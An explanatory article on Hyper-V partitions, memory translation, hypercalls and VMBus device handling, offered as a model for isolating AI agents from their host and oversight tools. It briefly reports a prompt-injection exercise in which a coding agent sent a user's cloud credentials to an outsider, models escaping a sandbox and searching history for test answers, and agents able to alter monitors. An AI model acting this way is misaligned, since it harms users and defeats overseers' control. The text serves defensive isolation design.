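# Hypervisor partitioning as a model for isolating AI agents from their host and their oversight tools

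## Background: hypervisors, partitions and AI agents

An AI agent asked to update a website runs commands that list the site's files, edit some of them, build the site and upload the result. The machine it works on usually also holds saved passwords, unrelated files, and monitoring software that records what the agent does and can stop it. On an ordinary computer, a program can do nearly everything its user's account can do, so a mistaken or manipulated agent could read the passwords, damage the files or switch off the monitoring software. The agent therefore needs to be isolated from the rest of the machine.

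Cloud providers have long faced a similar problem because they run strangers' programs on hardware that many customers share. They usually handle it with a hypervisor, software that runs beneath the operating systems and divides one computer's processors and memory among them. Microsoft's hypervisor, Hyper-V, underlies its Azure cloud and comes with some editions of Windows.

### Partitions and the direction of trust

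The hypervisor Hyper-V isolates operating systems from one another by running each in its own partition. According to Microsoft's *Hyper-V Architecture*, the parent partition (also called the root or host) runs Windows, has direct access to the physical devices and creates the child partitions, or guests, commonly known as virtual machines. Each child has a virtual view of the processor, a private region of memory, and virtual devices in place of a real disk and network card, so its operating system behaves as though it had a computer to itself. When a program in the child writes to the disk, the request normally travels over a message channel, the VMBus, to the parent, which handles the real hardware. A child can also call the hypervisor directly through a hypercall, much as a program makes a system call to its operating system.

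For the website job, the agent's commands could run in a child partition that holds a copy of the site's files and little else. The passwords would be stored on a disk that is not attached to that partition.

In this arrangement, a child partition has to trust its parent, but the parent does not trust the child. Baker (2007), the lead security engineer on the Windows kernel team, presented *Windows Server Virtualization & The Windows Hypervisor* at the Black Hat security conference before Microsoft first released the product. Baker told the audience to assume that guests are adversarial and that hostile code in a guest will use every processor mode it can get, find out exactly which hypervisor version it is running on, and attempt every hypercall. A parent can read and write its child's memory, set its processor registers, and have the hypervisor suspend the child whenever it does certain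 things. Baker listed protecting children from their parent among the things the product did not try to do.

This asymmetry makes the design attractive for agents, since the agent can run in the child while the people responsible for it keep control of the parent. But anyone who takes over the parent also controls every child. Baker therefore advised administrators to keep the parent minimal and not to run arbitrary applications or browse the web in it. Someone who runs an agent in a Hyper-V virtual machine on a personal laptop goes against that advice, because the parent is their everyday Windows system, with its browser and email.

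In 2007 Microsoft did not try to protect the hypervisor from the parent either, but its *Hypervisor security on the Azure fleet* now lists the boundary between those two among the ones the hypervisor enforces. Confidential virtual machines, which also came later, protect the guest from the host. The Linux kernel documentation's *Confidential Computing VMs* describes guests on Hyper-V whose memory the processor encrypts, and whose drivers check messages from the host in case the host is malicious. That suits a bank renting a cloud server, but it is the wrong protection for containing an agent because it hides the guest from the party who most needs to watch it.

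A container is a lighter alternative. It gives a program its own view of the file system, network ports and running processes, but the program still uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Isolation Modes* compares two kinds of container by running the same network test in each. In an ordinary Windows container, the test appears in the host's process list under the same process number, but in a container that has its own small virtual machine, the host's list shows only the process that runs the virtual machine. A flaw in the shared kernel that a contained program can reach may expose the host and every other container. Microsoft's *Container networking overview* warns that Windows containers "do not provide a hostile security boundary" and says not to use them to isolate untrusted code. Baker noted that even two virtual machines on one computer can never be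 as separate as two physical machines, since information can leak through the hardware they share.

### Agents, tools and oversight

A language model only produces text, which the program around it turns into action. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and describes the steps of that loop. The program first combines the user's request, its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any relevant memory into one body of text, and sends this to the model. The model's reply may contain a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a command, reading a file or querying a service. The program carries out the call, appends the result to the text and sends everything back to the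 model. This agent loop repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the program reaches its limit on steps.

Every effect on the machine therefore passes through a tool call, which looks like a good place for a check. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of an operating system, the tools to system calls, and the program that runs the loop to the kernel. They studied assistants in the style of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on its user's own machine and accepts third-party add-ons. In many of these, the comparison with a kernel fails because the loop, the tools, the memory and the file access all share one zone of trust. Some of their security rules are also just sentences in the model's instructions, which later text can lead the model to ignore.

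Many tools come from someone other than the agent's developer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes in *How we contain Claude across products* that a user can inspect a locally installed server and lock its version, whereas a remote server can change its behaviour after the user has approved it.

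An agent receives tool output in the same text as the user's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, where text placed in an agent's input leads it to follow someone else's instructions. A public code project's documentation file can contain such text even when the tool that fetched it is sound. Training makes models more resistant to these attacks. On a prompt injection benchmark, Anthropic reports a success rate of roughly 0.1% for single attempts against its Claude Opus 4.7 model, rising to 5 or 6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. These rates are low for a chatbot but more worrying for an agent that holds passwords and reads strangers' text all day.

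Operators also watch and limit agents with oversight tools: logs, monitors, policy engines that permit or refuse actions by rule, approval prompts and stop controls. The approval prompt is the most familiar of these and probably the weakest. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of requests and became less attentive as they received more of them. The company distinguishes supervising what an agent does from limiting what it can do, and now puts most of its engineering effort into limits. Supervision still depends on those limits, because a monitor is a program on some machine, and an agent that can write to that machine may be able to change the monitor.

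### Three sources of harm

Anthropic groups the risks by whether they come from the user, the model or an outside attacker. A careless or malicious user may tell the agent to skip an inconvenient check or run a destructive command that the user does not understand. The model may take a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. The company does not think greater capability solves this problem, because more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. An outside attacker may reach the agent through a web page, a file or a tool, or may attack the surrounding software by conventional means.

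These risks are worth separating because they defeat different defences. An approval prompt does little against a careless user, who is the person approving. A filter that searches incoming text for hostile instructions will find none when the model oversteps unprompted. Teaching a model to follow its user faithfully does not help when someone has deceived the user. Anthropic's security staff demonstrated this in an internal exercise in February 2026, when a researcher persuaded an employee by email to give Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine work. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address.

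A limit on what the agent can reach works the same way whichever of the three is behind the harm. If the credentials are not in the child partition, nobody can get them from it. But the limit can't protect what the agent needs to do its job, so an agent with permission to edit a website can still ruin it.

### The reference monitor

Security engineers had a standard for this kind of limit decades before AI agents existed. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, and it commissioned a panel to work out what that would take. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), started with a malicious user who already has a legitimate account and can run any program on it, whereas defences at the time mostly kept outsiders away from the machine. An agent with a command line has much the same access as that user.

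The panel's proposal was the reference monitor, a component that checks each attempt by a subject (a user or program) to use an object (a file, a device, an area of memory, another program) against a list of what that subject may do. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and entries such as "read" or "execute" where they meet. Anderson set three conditions for any working version:

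1. The monitor checks every access. If some programs escape the check, they become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two conditions themselves.
2. Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
3. The monitor is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The third condition is the least obvious and has proved the hardest to meet. Anderson argues for it by pointing out that friendly experts can find flaws by attacking a system, but if they find none, the owner still doesn't know whether it is secure. (No team the panel knew of had yet failed to break in.) Confidence has to come from examining the whole mechanism, which is feasible only if the mechanism is small.

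Anderson tested GCOS III, the operating system of a large Honeywell computer, against the conditions. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a sort. But to read a file or print a page, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the hardware did not check every access. The operating system as a whole also failed as a monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to examine completely and several teams had broken into it, which showed that it could be tampered with. Anderson thought that every other commercial system was open to similar criticism. The reason, according to the companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), is that a flaw anywhere in an operating system with unrestricted access to memory can give an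 attacker access to everything, so every part of it has to be correct.

The panel saw two ways forward. Engineers could build a new operating system around a small checking core, or they could put the core underneath, in a control program that gives each user a virtual machine. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* (Karger, Zurko and colleagues, 1990) describes a Digital Equipment Corporation research project that took the second approach. A VMM, or virtual-machine monitor, is another name for a hypervisor. The team chose this approach largely because a processor's interface is comparatively simple and seldom changes, while an operating system's is large and changes all the time. In their design, breaking into one virtual machine's operating system would not affect the checking core, or any other virtual machine except those that shared a disk with it.

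The simplicity made access control less detailed. The subjects in Karger and colleagues' system were mostly whole virtual machines, and a virtual disk counted as a single object whatever files it held. Hyper-V's partitions are similarly coarse. A hypervisor can keep the website agent away from the disk with the passwords, but it can't distinguish a correct edit to the home page from a defacement.

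Anderson's conditions are still in official use. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of one entry in the US government's catalogue of security controls, repeats them almost word for word, although none of the catalogue's standard baselines requires the control. NIST's *general reference monitor concept*, a definition from the US standards institute, extends the idea to "any mechanism that enforces a constraint", which is broad enough to cover a program that vets an agent's tool calls. But Anderson assumed that the system knows who its users are, that the hardware works, and that some outside authority has decided who may do what. The last assumption matters a good deal for agents, because a monitor that perfectly enforces a foolish permission still allows harm.

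The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Microsoft kept device drivers and other companies' code out of the hypervisor to make this base smaller at its lowest level. But because child partitions must trust their parent, the base for an ordinary Hyper-V guest also includes the parent's copy of Windows, its drivers and the software that manages the virtual machines. Together these are much larger than the system that Anderson judged too big to examine, so on a strict reading Hyper-V fails the third condition, however small the hypervisor is.

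What belongs in the base also depends on the security claim. The claim that the agent cannot read the passwords requires the processor, the hypervisor and the parent partition to work. The claim that the agent cannot send customer records to a stranger also relies on the egress controls, the rules on which outside addresses the agent's machine may contact. The claim that the agent will not publish a wrong price adds the model to the base, unless a person or another program checks each page. Nobody can yet test a language model as completely as Anderson's third condition requires.

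## How Hyper-V separates memory and processors

While the website agent runs in a child partition, its owner might open a password manager in the parent. The agent's files and the owner's passwords would then share the same memory chips and processors. Hyper-V keeps them apart by controlling which physical memory each partition's addresses refer to, and by taking over the processor when a guest attempts an operation that the hypervisor must handle.

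### From a guest's address to a real one

On an ordinary computer, programs use virtual addresses, and the operating system keeps page tables that tell the processor which physical address each one maps to. The tables map memory in pages, which are blocks of 4,096 bytes on most PCs. Inside a child partition, the physical addresses in the page tables aren't the hardware's real addresses. In Microsoft's *Hypervisor Data Types for Address Spaces and Memory Pages*, the guest virtual address is the one a program uses, the guest physical address is what the guest's operating system treats as physical memory, and the system physical address belongs to the actual hardware. Every partition has its own guest physical addresses, starting from zero, but the computer has only one set of system physical addresses.

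The processor therefore translates twice whenever a guest touches memory:

1. A program in the guest reads or writes a virtual address. The processor looks it up in the page tables of the guest's operating system and gets a guest physical address.
2. The processor looks up the guest physical address in a second set of tables, which the hypervisor controls, and gets a system physical address.
3. The entry in the second table also records whether the guest may read, write or execute that page. If there is an entry and it allows the access, the access goes ahead. Otherwise the processor stops the guest and hands control to the hypervisor.

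The second lookup is second-level address translation. Intel calls the tables extended page tables, and AMD calls them nested page tables. According to *Virtualization technologies*, a sample chapter from Microsoft Press' *Windows Internals*, the first version of Hyper-V did this work in software, and Hyper-V has relied on the hardware for it since Windows 8.1. The hypervisor fills in the tables and the processor reads them, so an access that the tables allow doesn't run any hypervisor code.

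A small example shows the three possible outcomes. Say that the second table holds these entries for three neighbouring guest pages:

| Guest page | Real page | Rights | If the guest writes to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,212 | read, write | The write goes ahead |
| 6 | 3,047 | read | The processor stops the guest (access violation) |
| 7 | none | none | The processor stops the guest (unmapped page) |

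A program run by the agent writes to byte 100 of a virtual page that the guest's operating system has placed in guest page 5. The guest physical address is therefore 5 × 4,096 + 100, or 20,580. The second table maps guest page 5 to real page 9,212, so the data is stored at real address 9,212 × 4,096 + 100, or 37,732,452, which nothing in the guest needs.

The write to page 6 fails because the page's entry doesn't grant write access, and any access to page 7 fails because that page has no entry. In either case, the hypervisor suspends the guest's processor and sends the parent a message. Microsoft's *Memory Access Messages* lists the message's contents: the type of access, the guest addresses, up to 16 bytes of the instructions that the guest was running, and the values in the processor's general registers. The parent can use this information to work out what the guest was trying to do. It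 can then supply a page, relax the access rights, or carry out the instruction for the guest before letting it continue. According to Microsoft's *Page Access Rights*, an x64 processor validates an entire access before it moves any data, so a four-byte write that straddles pages 5 and 6 changes neither page.

### Why a child cannot name memory it was not given

Suppose the passwords are in real page 9,999. An attacker who has taken over the guest's kernel can write anything into the guest's own page tables, including the number 9,999. But the processor treats that number as *guest* page 9,999 and looks it up in the second table, which maps it either to one of the guest's own pages or to nothing. No number the guest writes can lead to the passwords, because no entry in the second table points to their page. The guest cannot edit the second table either. Microsoft states that system software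 running in a partition cannot modify the protections that the hypervisor manages.

With second-level translation, an attacker who takes control of the guest's kernel can still reach only the memory the guest already had. By contrast, when an operating system blocks access to a password file, it relies on a check in its own kernel, which anyone who controls that kernel can skip.

The parent decides what goes into the table by using a hypercall to map pages into its child. According to Microsoft's *HvMapGpaPages function*, only the partition's own parent can make this call, except that the root can use it to change access rights on its own pages. Microsoft's *GPA Space* adds that a parent must specify the pages by its own guest physical addresses, so it can only pass on memory that it has itself. In the root partition, those addresses are the same as the real ones, which gives the root nearly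 all the machine's memory. The main exception is the hypervisor's own memory, which Microsoft Press says the hypervisor keeps out of the root's table by putting an invalid entry in place of its pages.

### Virtual processors and intercepts

A guest's operating system treats a virtual processor as a physical one. To the hypervisor, it is a set of register values and other saved state. The hypervisor loads this state onto a real processor for a short time and then saves it again, much as an operating system switches between programs. An administrator can limit how much of a real processor each virtual processor gets, so a runaway program in the agent's partition need not slow down everything else.

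Most of the guest's instructions run directly on the hardware at full speed. A few make the processor leave the guest and switch to the hypervisor, which runs at a higher privilege level than any operating system's kernel. The hypervisor may handle the instruction itself and return the processor to the guest, or it may send an intercept message for other software to handle. The failed accesses to pages 6 and 7 were such intercepts. Microsoft's *Virtualization Host* lists others that a parent can request, including a child's use of input/output ports (an old way of addressing devices), of special processor registers, and of the CPUID instruction, which programs use to find out what the processor can do.

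Some events cause an intercept even if the parent has not requested one. Microsoft's *Unsolicited Intercept Types* (2013) lists an exception from which the guest's processor cannot recover. If this happens in a child, the hypervisor suspends the virtual processor and notifies the parent. The root has no parent, so the hypervisor treats the same event as fatal and restarts the root's operating system. An agent's supervisor in the parent therefore keeps running if the agent crashes its guest, but stops if a program crashes the parent.

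Intercept messages go either to the parent or to a more privileged layer inside the same partition, according to Microsoft's *Inter-Partition Communication*. They give the recipient control over very small events. For example, the parent can learn from a message that a certain instruction tried to write to guest page 6, but not that the agent was saving a new home page.

Separate tables and registers don't fully isolate partitions that share a physical processor. Many processor cores run two threads at once, and the threads share a cache, a small store of recently used data. The flaws known as Meltdown, Spectre and Foreshadow let a program use the cache to infer data that its address tables should have hidden. Microsoft's main defence is HyperClear, which has three parts, according to Microsoft Press. The scheduler never lets the two threads of a core run virtual processors from different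 virtual machines at the same time. While working for one virtual processor, the hypervisor maps only that processor's private data and whatever is safe to share, so other guests' secrets aren't mapped where they could leak. It also scrubs sensitive data. By default, the hypervisor does the scheduling on servers, but desktops and laptops use a "root scheduler", which involves the parent's Windows in deciding what runs where. Someone who runs an agent on a laptop therefore relies on the parent slightly more than a cloud provider does.

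### A hypercall from start to finish

A guest can also call the hypervisor on purpose, and often does so to post a message, a short note that the hypervisor delivers to another partition. Guests use this call when setting up the VMBus. Lan (2021), a Microsoft engineer, added Linux support for the call in guests with encrypted memory.

Before its first hypercall, the guest's operating system has to identify itself by writing to a special register. On Intel and AMD machines it then picks a place in its memory where the hypervisor will make a page of code appear. The guest makes hypercalls by calling this code, because the instruction that switches to the hypervisor differs between the two makers' processors. From there, Microsoft's specification has the call proceed as follows on a 64-bit x86 machine:

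1. **Kernel mode.** The caller must be running in the guest's most privileged mode. If an ordinary program tries, the processor raises an exception and the call never happens. A command that the agent runs would first have to get control of the guest's kernel.
2. **The input.** The kernel writes a 256-byte block to memory. Microsoft gives the layout for this particular call: 4 bytes for the connection to use, 4 reserved bytes, 4 for the type of message, 4 for its length, and room for up to 240 bytes of content. The block must start at a multiple of 8 bytes and must not cross into another page.
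3. **The call code.** The kernel puts a 64-bit control value in one register, with the code for posting a message, 0x005C, in the lowest 16 bits. It puts the guest physical address of the block in a second register. Calls that return data use a third register for the address where the output should go, but this one returns only a status.
4. **The switch.** The kernel calls the hypervisor's page of code. The virtual processor stops running the guest until the call returns.
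5. **The checks.** The hypervisor makes sure that it recognises the code, that the reserved bits are zero and that the guest is allowed to read the page that holds the input. The partition must have the privilege to post messages, or the call fails with an "access denied" status. The connection must exist, and the length must not exceed 240 bytes.
6. **The action.** The hypervisor takes a free buffer, fills in a header and the content, and adds the message to the recipient's queue. When the recipient has a free slot, the hypervisor copies the message there and tries to raise an interrupt to announce it.
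7. **The result.** The call returns a 64-bit value whose lowest 16 bits hold the status. Success means that the message is in the queue. It doesn't mean that anyone has read it.

The hypervisor tries to finish any call from a guest within 50 microseconds. A longer call returns early and resumes when the guest's processor runs the same instruction again, so a guest can't occupy a physical processor with one very large request.

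The connection number works rather like a guest address. A guest can send a message only over a connection that is already tied to a receiving port in some partition, so it cannot message any partition it chooses. The hypervisor also rejects any message type whose highest bit is set, because it reserves those types for its own messages. This prevents a guest from sending its parent a forged intercept.

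When a call has several errors, the order in which the hypervisor detects them is undefined, but Microsoft gives priority to the more secure error. It prefers "access denied" to a status that would reveal something about the system's state to an unprivileged caller.

### Input that changes during the call

Step 4 stops only the virtual processor that made the call. Any others in the partition keep running and can write to the memory that holds the input. Microsoft tells guests not to do this but concedes that "there is nothing to prevent other virtual processors from doing so". Microsoft also allows the hypervisor to read the input in pieces, at any time between the call and the action, and warns that a guest that changes the input during the call may crash or corrupt its own partition.

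That is fair to a badly written guest, but the hypervisor also has to protect itself from a hostile one. A careless hypervisor might read the message length, accept it as 200, and then read it again when copying the content. If another processor changes the number to 60,000 between the two reads, the hypervisor copies far more than its buffer can hold.

The defence is to copy the input once into memory that the guest cannot access, check the copy, and act only on that copy. This rule follows from the warning, though Microsoft's page on the hypercall interface does not state it. The rule applies to any component that checks requests from an untrusted source. For example, a program that approves an agent's script must ensure that the script it runs is the one it approved.

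### Privileges

Step 5 included a privilege check. Each partition has a set of yes-or-no privileges, each of which gives access to a group of hypercalls or special registers. Microsoft's *Partition Privilege Flags* (2013) describes how a parent sets them for its child. Microsoft Press reports that the hypervisor refuses changes once any of the child's virtual processors has started, so neither an attacker inside the guest nor a parent that someone has tricked can get more privileges granted later.

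A partition needs the CreatePartitions privilege to act as a parent. According to Microsoft's *HV_PARTITION_PRIVILEGE_MASK*, this privilege permits the hypercall that creates a partition and every other hypercall that only works on a partition's children. In the usual sequence Microsoft describes, the parent creates the partition, sets its properties, initialises it, adds virtual processors, sets up their registers and memory, and starts the first one. Later it can read and change the registers, take memory away, install intercepts, or stop the processors and delete the partition. A separate privilege, AccessMemoryPool, lets the parent give the hypervisor memory for the records that each partition needs. The parent then loses access to those pages. Two more privileges, CreatePort and ConnectPort, let it set up message channels.

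An ordinary child partition can read the time, manage its own interrupts and start its own additional processors, but it can't create partitions or control existing ones. Published accounts differ on whether it can post messages. Microsoft Press lists that privilege among the root's defaults but not the child's, yet in Lan's code Linux guests make the call. The parent's software probably adds the privilege before the child starts, which it is allowed to do.

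### Two mediators

In Hyper-V, the hypervisor handles most hypercalls, and the parent partition serves most devices. The way people use the name "Hyper-V" encourages the common simplification that the hypervisor stands between a virtual machine and everything else. The Linux kernel documentation's *Overview* notes that it usually uses the name for both the hypervisor and the management service in the parent partition, without saying which does what.

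When a message is posted, the hypervisor checks that the sender may post, that the connection exists and that the length is legal, then delivers the content without interpreting it. If the content is part of a disk request, the parent's software has to interpret it and decide what to do. A malformed disk request can pass the hypervisor's checks because they don't cover the meaning of the content.

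The parent also does some work that appears to belong to the hypervisor. It usually decides how to answer a memory intercept. Microsoft also defines extended hypercalls, with codes above 0x8000, which look like any other hypercall to the guest. Microsoft Press lists a privilege that lets a child trigger an intercept in the root partition by making an extended hypercall, so at least some of these calls reach the parent.

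Microsoft's *mshv_root_main.c*, a driver in the Linux kernel, now allows a Linux root partition to run virtual machines on the Hyper-V hypervisor, although Microsoft Press says that only Windows can fill the parent's role. Whether the parent runs Windows or Linux, an operator can learn nothing about its operating system from evidence that the hypervisor is sound.

### How close this comes to a reference monitor

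Anderson's first condition was that the monitor must check every access. Second-level translation meets this condition very well for a guest's memory accesses, because the processor applies the tables to each one and the guest cannot turn them off. The tables do not cover devices that read and write memory without going through the processor, so those devices need their own translation unit. The tables also don't stop leaks through a shared cache, which HyperClear was built to address, because the attacker never makes an access that the tables forbid.

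The design also protects well against tampering by the child, which is the second condition. The child can't access the hypervisor's memory or its own second-level tables, and it can't change its own privileges. The parent can change the child's tables at any time, by design, because the agent's supervisor needs that power.

Hyper-V only partly meets the third condition, that people can analyse the whole monitor. Leinenbach and Santen (2009), in *Verifying the Microsoft Hyper-V Hypervisor with VCC*, put the hypervisor at about 100,000 lines of C and 5,000 lines of assembly code. That is far smaller than Windows but still a lot to examine completely. Outsiders also lack a full description of what the hypervisor should do. Microsoft's *Hyper-V Hypervisor Top-Level Functional Specification* is written in ordinary prose, not a formal language. Chappell (2016), an independent analyst of Windows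 internals, compared its list of privileges with the definitions in Microsoft's own software and found that the specification lagged behind. Microsoft did not document flags introduced with Windows 10 in 2015 until February 2017, and it marked some others only as "reserved".

Formal verification is the most thorough way to meet the third condition. It is a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a program behaves as its specification requires for every possible input. Microsoft researchers built a tool named VCC to try this on Hyper-V, and worked with a German research project, Verisoft XT, from 2007 to 2010. Programmers annotated each C function with what must be true before it runs, what it guarantees afterwards, and which rules any shared data must always obey. VCC turned the code and annotations into logical formulas, which an automatic prover then tried to prove. The rules for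 shared data were the hard part because a hypervisor runs on many processors at once, and any of them may change a structure that another is using.

The team did not finish the verification. *Theory of Multi Core Hypervisor Verification* (Cohen, Paul and Schmaltz, 2013) reports that by 2010 the team had verified crucial and tricky portions of the code but was far from an overall theory of why such a hypervisor is correct, even on paper. One difficulty is that VCC assumed a well-behaved memory and a working call stack, which a hypervisor has to set up for itself. The proofs also apply only to the code of that time. Microsoft has since added features and hypercalls, and a proof about old code doesn't carry over to new code unless someone redoes the work.

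The best-known complete proof is for seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating system kernel cut down to the few functions that need full privilege. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that its 8,700 lines of C do what an abstract specification requires, which took about 20 person-years. Later work proved that the kernel enforces limits on which components can change or read one another's data, and extended the original proof to a version that acts as a hypervisor on some Arm processors. These proofs show that it is possible to verify a hypervisor core about a tenth the size of Hyper-V's.

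The 2009 version of this proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware were correct, and it covered only a single processor core. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors. The proofs about reading other components' data don't cover timing, so they don't rule out the kind of leak that HyperClear addresses. Like Anderson's monitor, they also assume sensible permissions.

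The proofs don't cover the virtual devices either. On seL4, a separate program without kernel privileges provides them to the guest, so a flaw in that program can expose only what the kernel lets it access. In Hyper-V, most virtual devices are provided by the parent partition, which has access to almost everything.

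## How a child partition's device requests reach the hardware

The parent's software for virtual disks, network cards and displays must act on requests that a hostile guest may have written. Tracing one disk read from start to finish shows what the parent must check and how little it must interpret.

Suppose the website agent runs a build program that opens the home page template. The guest's operating system has no copy of the template in memory, so it has to read it from disk. The guest's disk is actually one large file, called the virtual disk, on a drive that belongs to the parent.

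### Opening a channel

The read travels over a VMBus channel, which the guest sets up when it starts. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *VMBus*, the guest and the parent first negotiate a protocol version, and the guest then requests offers for its devices. The parent sends one for each virtual device in the machine's configuration, and the guest loads a driver for each. A guest therefore can't open a channel to a device that its owner left out of the configuration.

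Each of these drivers is half of a pair. The virtualization service client in the guest turns the operating system's requests into messages, and the virtualization service provider in the parent acts on them. Microsoft's *First Steps in Hyper-V Research* (2018) lists pairs for storage, networking, 3D video and physical devices that the parent hands to a guest. All four providers run in the parent's kernel.

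The client sets aside guest memory for two ring buffers, one for messages to the parent and one for messages back, and gives the parent a list of the pages. A ring buffer is a block of memory that the sender fills in order, going back to the start when it reaches the end. Two numbers in a header page record where the sender will write next and how far the receiver has read. The ring is empty when the numbers are equal, so the sender must leave at least one byte free or a full ring would look empty.

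The guest provides this memory, but the parent uses some of its own resources to track it. Hyper-V limits how much memory a guest can share so that a rogue guest can't exhaust the host's resources. The limit has been about 1,280 MB since Windows Server 2019.

### The read, there and back

The build program requests the template by name. The guest's file system looks up the name and finds that the file fills 16 blocks of 512 bytes each, starting at block 1,000,000 of the disk. After this lookup, the request does not contain the name.

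The storage client takes over next. FreeBSD's *hv_storvsc*, the manual page for the client in that open-source operating system, explains that the client looks to the rest of the guest like an ordinary adapter for SCSI, a long-established standard for sending commands to disks. It converts each command into a message and passes the message to the VMBus driver, which copies it into the outgoing ring. In simplified form, the message for the template holds these values:

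| Part of the message | In this example | What the parent has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction number | 71 | Nothing, since it only returns the number with its reply |
| Command | Read | The virtual disk supports this command |
| First block and number of blocks | 1,000,000 and 16 | The last block, 1,000,015, is still on the disk |
| Memory for the data | Guest pages 40 and 41 | The guest has these pages, and they can hold 8,192 bytes |

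The right-hand column lists checks inferred from the damage a false value could do. According to the Linux kernel documentation, Microsoft has not published a specification of the VMBus, so there is no official list of the checks.

The message is now in memory that the guest and the parent share, so it doesn't pass through the hypervisor. The guest uses the hypervisor only to signal the parent, and it should do so only if the ring was empty before it added the message. If the ring already held messages, the parent is working through them and will reach the new one. Needless signals could waste the parent's processing time, so Hyper-V may suspend a guest for a few seconds if it sends too many.

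The guest can write to the whole ring, including the two numbers in the header and the length of each message, so the parent must check that these values don't lead it outside the ring. It also has to stop the guest from changing a message after the check. The Microsoft engineers Joly and Bialek (2018) show in *A Dive in to Hyper-V Architecture and Vulnerabilities* that code in the parent receives each message in a buffer outside the shared memory. A hypervisor needs the same defence for the input to a hypercall.

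The contents of a file don't need that defence, because a guest that changes a page while the parent is writing it to the virtual disk corrupts only its own data.

The parent must treat every page number in a message as a guest page number and translate it through that guest's own mappings, which lead only to the guest's memory. Otherwise, an attacker in the guest could copy the owner's passwords, which were in real page 9,999 in the previous section. The attacker would send a *write* command that names page 9,999 as the source of the data, and the parent would copy the passwords onto the agent's disk. The guest's second-level table wouldn't prevent this, because the parent would be the one reading the memory.

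After these checks, the provider works out where the virtual disk file stores block 1,000,000 and requests the data from the parent's storage software. An ordinary Windows driver then reads the physical drive. This takes a few layers of software on a laptop, but a server cluster may have many more. DataON, a storage vendor, counts ten or more layers between a program in a guest and the flash memory in a cluster that runs Azure Local, Microsoft's version of Azure for customers' own premises. These lower layers receive a file position that the provider has already checked, so none of them has to interpret the guest's message.

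The data goes into guest pages 40 and 41. The provider then puts a reply in the other ring, with the number 71 and a status, and signals the guest if that ring was empty. The client may have several requests waiting, so it uses the number to match the reply to its request. The guest's operating system hands the data to the build program, which continues as if it had read a real disk.

The message to the parent doesn't indicate that the file was a template, which program requested it or why. If the agent had opened a list of customers instead, only the numbers in the message would have been different. The parent could open the virtual disk and work out which file contains block 1,000,000, but it can serve the request safely without doing so.

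### Emulated devices and the worker process

Devices that use the VMBus are called synthetic, because no physical hardware works that way. An operating system without Hyper-V's drivers can't use them, so the parent also imitates some real hardware that most systems already support. Microsoft's examples of these emulated devices are the IDE disk controller and the PS/2 port, an old connection for keyboards and mice.

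To read from an IDE disk, the guest writes to a series of numbered input/output ports. It writes the number of blocks to one port, the address of the first block, a byte at a time, to several others, and the command to another. Each write causes an intercept, which the hypervisor forwards to the parent. According to Joly and Bialek, an emulator in the parent registers the ports it handles and receives each access as a port address, a size and a value. Other devices appear to the guest as a range of memory. The emulator registers that range, and any access to it stops the guest, as with guest page 7 in the earlier example.

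The emulator gets the same block number and length as the storage provider, but it has to assemble them from the guest's separate writes. It must keep track of what the guest has written so far and handle a guest that writes the pieces in the wrong order or stops halfway. For devices that appear as memory, the parent may also have to decode the guest's instruction and carry it out. Microsoft describes the instruction emulator and the virtual devices as highly complex. Emulation is also slow because one read causes many intercepts, and the FreeBSD project calls its performance unsatisfactory.

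The emulators run in a worker process, an ordinary program in the parent, rather than in the parent's kernel. Hyper-V's management service starts a separate worker process for each running virtual machine, so a guest that crashes its emulated disk controller takes down only its own worker process. An attacker who takes over the emulator gets the rights of that process, which are much narrower than the kernel's. If all the guests shared one process, a fault triggered by one could stop the others' devices or expose their data. The management service manages every virtual machine, but Joly and Bialek note that guests cannot send it input directly.

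This protection has two gaps. The first is that the storage and network providers run in the parent's kernel, and every guest depends on them. When the website agent reads its template over the VMBus, which is the faster and simpler route, code in the kernel interprets the message instead of code in the worker process, so a serious enough fault there could crash the parent and all its guests.

The second gap is that a worker process still runs in the parent partition. An attacker who controls one has left the virtual machine, and only Windows' access controls separate them from the rest of the parent. Microsoft treats this as equivalent to a guest-to-host escape, even though the hypervisor is still intact. Microsoft also agrees with Joly and Bialek that the most interesting targets for someone attacking Hyper-V are the components in the parent, not the hypervisor.

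Microsoft's OpenVMM, a newer program for running virtual machines, addresses both gaps. Microsoft says OpenVMM keeps as much device code as possible outside the kernel and can split unrelated parts into separate processes with few privileges. Microsoft wrote it in the programming language Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that lead to escapes. The company released the source code in late 2024, including Hyper-V's VMBus devices, so outsiders can now read one version of the checks that it never documented.

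### Devices the parent hands over

A guest can also control a physical device directly, through a Hyper-V feature called Discrete Device Assignment. Owners mostly use it for graphics processors (GPUs) and fast solid-state drives (NVMe). According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PCI pass-thru devices*, the parent offers the device over the VMBus and helps the guest configure it. After that, the guest's driver accesses the hardware directly. If the website agent had such a drive in place of its virtual disk, it could read the template without the request passing through any software in the parent.

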